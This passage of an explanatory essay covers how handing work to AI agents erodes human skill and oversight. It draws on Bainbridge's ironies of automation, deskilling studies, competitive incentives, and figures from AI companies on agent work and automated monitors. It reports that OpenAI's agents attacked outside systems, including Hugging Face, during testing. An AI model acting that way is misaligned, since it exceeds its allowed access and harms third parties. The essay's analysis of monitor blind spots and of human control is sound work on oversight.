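| Skill | She hasn't compared quotations for two years | She takes a day over an hour's work and chooses badly |
| Time | Her manager gives her three other jobs | She sees the alert after the order has gone out |
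| Staff | Two of the three buyers leave | One person faces 300 open orders |
| Technical access | Only the agent can log in to the new ordering system | She has to find an engineer first |
| A workable alternative | The firm deletes its old reordering rule | Stopping the agent means that nobody orders boxes |

Each loss saves money at first. Letting two buyers go might save €90,000 a year, and boxes will keep arriving on time until the agent fails. In the earlier model of a buyer and an AI, the buyer put less effort into each decision when the AI was likely to settle it. A buyer who does this for several years may be unable to do the work well even when she tries.

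### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation produces this result. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied the people who run industrial plants. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable and inefficient. They leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and ask him to watch the machine and take over if it fails.
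2. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a novice overshoots. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. He may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.
3. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn what works mainly by seeing the results of their own decisions, so a classroom course can't replace practice.
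4. The operator lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over in order to build one up. In an emergency there is no time for that.
5. He usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than in ordinary operation.

Automation leaves people with the rare, hard cases and removes the practice that would have prepared them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

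Watching the machine doesn't keep the operator in practice. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display for more than about half an hour without losing attention if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the firm installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging its decisions.

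Suppose the furniture maker's buyer used to place 1,000 orders a year, and 20 of them went wrong in ways that took skill to fix, such as a supplier going bankrupt. If an agent takes over the rest, she still handles those 20. A better agent leaves her only the worst two, so she gets a hard case about every six months and may not have spoken to a supplier in between.

Bainbridge drew her examples from process plants and aircraft, and didn't measure how fast skills fade. Her points about knowledge and current information also apply to buying boxes, although that work needs none of the fine timing she describes. She also noted a concern that later generations of supervisors would lack the skills of the first, who had been manual operators. A firm could easily miss this problem for a decade, until its last experienced buyer retires.

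### Skill loss that researchers have measured

The best-known recent measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use an AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

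Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. One reason to suspect this is that even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it.

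Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from choosing a supplier. Similar before-and-after figures for buyers, traders or managers are hard to find, but there is a case from accounting. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that stopped using software for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Its accountants then found they could no longer do parts of the work themselves. While the software ran well, they had paid less attention to what it was doing, let their own knowledge lapse and checked its results less, which made them depend on it more. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss of skill. The study covers one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants beforehand, so it shows how skill can disappear but not how much or how quickly.

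New employees may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assistant's users averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. A trainee buyer who asks the agent why it rejected supplier C might similarly learn more than one who just forwards its orders.

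### The competitive argument

A firm that knows all this might still let its capacity go because its rivals do. The argument has three premises:

1. Once machines do most of a process, the remaining human steps limit its speed.
2. A rival that removes those steps becomes faster or cheaper and wins business.
3. As machines improve, each human step costs more in lost output, so keeping it gets harder to justify every year.

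Firms would then remove people from the process even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept them.

The first and third premises follow from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a purchase takes ten hours, eight for finding and comparing suppliers and two for a manager's review. Dropping the review saves 20% of the time. If an agent cuts the eight hours to six minutes, the purchase takes 2.1 hours, and dropping the review saves 95%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Human code review became a bottleneck, and Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change.

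The second premise holds in some markets and not in others. A trading firm may gain a great deal by acting a fraction of a second sooner, but a furniture maker gains almost nothing by ordering boxes two hours sooner if they take four days to arrive. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, apply the argument to companies that use AI to build better AI. These companies expect an early lead to compound, which would make every delay a serious disadvantage.

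Even where speed wins business, other costs can exceed the gain. Suppose two firms each choose whether to keep human review. The table shows one firm's profit.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival removes review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 100 | 70 |
| Firm removes review | 120 | 90 |

A firm gains 20 by removing review, whatever its rival does, so both firms remove it and each ends up with 90 instead of 100. If removing review also lowered a firm's payoff by more than 20 in some other way, both would keep it.

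Liability could impose that cost, but only if someone can trace the harm to the firm and a court or regulator makes the firm pay for it. Knight Capital's settlement with the SEC was a small fraction of its trading loss.

Customers can also insist that a human be involved. Visa expects most purchases by AI agents to need the customer's consent at first, and players in the bargaining game preferred an adviser to a delegate. But customers can't reward a firm for human review they don't see. Someone buying a chair, for example, doesn't know whether a person reviewed the order for its box.

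Regulation that requires every competitor to keep human review removes the advantage of dropping it. This works less well against rivals abroad. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* lists as an open question whether an American slowdown is credible if China doesn't accept similar limits. A firm could also comply by keeping a reviewer who approves everything, in which case it would still be paying for review after losing the ability to intervene.

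Failures have changed what AI companies do. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during testing, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Meta delayed an AI agent called Muse over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cites the delay as evidence that companies already have strong incentives to be careful. These decisions contradict any version of the argument in which competition makes it impossible for any company to stop.

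They don't refute a weaker version of the claim, because OpenAI's slowdown was temporary and followed an incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Two months later, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

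Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. The second claim matches the table, where a firm drops to 70 if it is the only one to keep review. That claim also serves the interests of a company that wants to continue development.

### Work, review and decisions at AI companies

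AI companies are the best place to look for the loss of human capacity, because they use more agents than almost anyone else and have begun to publish figures. Pistillo and colleagues call the process "handoff" and divide it into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

Anthropic grades its AI research and development on a scale from 0, for tasks done without AI, to 5, for tasks done without humans. At level 4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5. Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's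 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Researchers are therefore left with the harder work, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

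Machines also do nearly all of the review. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderately serious alerts for people to examine. That is between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions, and the share at Anthropic is smaller. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, an automated monitor also checks each action before the agent carries it out. In August this monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 out of a billion.

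Decision-making has shifted to AI the least. People still set overall research directions, and senior staff make "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether to release a model. In the executive summary of their report, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. The figure doesn't support this, because a person still supervises and approves the work that AI leads. In the body of the report, they also describe decision-making as the least advanced part.

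Pistillo and colleagues argue for regulation in which a US government centre would set a reporting standard and independent assessors would examine what companies disclose. Apollo already tests AI companies' monitoring systems, so it could gain work from such a rule. The request is still reasonable, because outsiders can currently check very little. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify.

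There are some signs that people at these companies are losing the ability to do the work they delegate. One Anthropic employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, researchers now post less in a channel for asking colleagues for help, and one team has ended its support sessions with human staff, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A manager who switched the agents off would have to accept a loss of roughly that size.

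None of this measures skill. An engineer who no longer writes code may still read it well, and many managers supervise work they stopped doing years ago.

### Whether machine review is a loss

If machines review better than people, giving them the review may make a firm safer. Anthropic studied the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed the bugs. OpenAI's monitor flagged every problem that employees reported separately, plus others they hadn't reported. People get tired, and in Anthropic's planted-command test they caught far fewer dangerous commands than an automated check did.

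Both companies' findings are less conclusive than they look. Anthropic's test covers only bugs that people had missed, so it can't measure how many bugs people catch that the machine would miss. OpenAI compared its monitor with employees' reports, so any problem that both missed wouldn't appear in the comparison.

Such problems matter more when the agent and its reviewer are similar models, because they may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 100 bad changes to a firm's software. Eighty are ordinary errors that cost €1,000 each if nobody catches them. The other 20 come from a misunderstanding that the AI reviewer shares, and cost €10,000 each. A tired person catches 30% of each kind. The AI reviewer catches 90% of the ordinary errors and none of the shared ones.

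| Reviewer | Ordinary errors missed | Shared errors missed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 56 | 14 | €196,000 |
| AI | 8 | 20 | €208,000 |
| AI, then person | 5.6 | 14 | €145,600 |

The AI catches more than twice as many errors as the person but leaves the firm slightly worse off. If the errors the two models share also cost €1,000 each, the firm would lose €28,000 with the AI and €70,000 with the person. The comparison depends on how many errors the models share and how much they cost, and AI companies have published little about either.

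A firm needs an independent standard to find out what its AI systems miss. For many kinds of work that standard is a competent person, so a firm that loses its human reviewers may also lose its ability to discover those mistakes. It can partly replace the reviewers by planting errors and checking whether the systems catch them, but this only covers mistakes that somebody has thought of. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what AI monitors flag, so the quality of the remaining human review is also unknown.

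### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of these companies argued in public that month about how much humanity should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) set off the argument by reporting in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic believe humanity should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI.

NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." It also quotes Altman's colleague Dean Ball, who called acceptance of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added that only some of the people who expect it think it would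 be good.

Amodei replied that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He distinguished this from automating a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said his views on that were mixed. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He also accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeat slogans about human control while selling similar products.

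The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. In February he said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That is compatible with his denial if he meant tasks such as driving, but it still concerns decisions that lives depend on.

No named person defends AI government in these reports, so the executives may disagree less than the headlines suggest. Amodei is largely right that the companies behave alike. In November, OpenAI used 5.7 working days of agent effort for each day of human work, although its chief executive wants people to keep their agency.

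However, his distinction between governing and doing tasks is less secure than he suggests. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate. One reason, following Bainbridge's argument, is that people who hand over enough tasks can lose the knowledge they need to make the decisions they kept, even though no one chose to give those decisions up.

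### Practice, reserved decisions and kept alternatives

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. Aviation provides some evidence. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew had kept those skills better. Nearly all of a buyer's skill is mental, so it may fade in the same way.

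The furniture maker could have its buyer place 50 of the year's 1,000 orders without the agent. Each order would take 20 minutes of her time, worth €10, so the practice would cost €500 a year. If staying in practice let her save the firm €10,000 when the agent fails, this would be worthwhile once the chance of such a failure exceeded 5% a year. Nobody knows whether 50 orders are enough to preserve her skill, but the firm could compare her choices with the agent's to see whether hers get worse.

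When a human buyer handles some of the orders, she should do them in place of the agent, not alongside it. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Simulated emergencies are also limited, because they can't include faults that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her criticism to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. For example, a detailed emergency manual may persuade a firm that it no longer needs an experienced buyer.

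A second method is to reserve some decisions for people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. They used that power when they paused training after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which. Irreversible decisions are the obvious candidates.

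There is little direct evidence that reserving decisions for people preserves their judgement. Analysts in the coin-flip experiment formally made every choice and still mostly sided with their agent. The furniture maker could have its buyer write down her preferred packaging supplier, with reasons, before she sees the agent's recommendation. That at least makes her think the choice through herself, although it takes longer than approving a proposal.

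Finally, a firm can keep a way to work without its agents. The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro had to disconnect its computer systems after a cyberattack in March 2019. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but output fell to about half its normal level in the extruded products division, which depended more on the systems, though the divisions also differed in other ways. AI didn't cause the shutdown, but a firm that suddenly had to switch off its agents would face a similar problem.

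A firm's old way of buying can stop working if nobody uses it, just as people lose skills they don't practise. Suppliers close dormant accounts, passwords expire, and a reordering rule from 2024 may still order boxes for a chair the firm no longer makes. The furniture maker could switch its agent off for one announced week a year and buy its packaging the old way. If the boxes don't arrive, the firm will learn that the old way has failed while it can still switch the agent back on.
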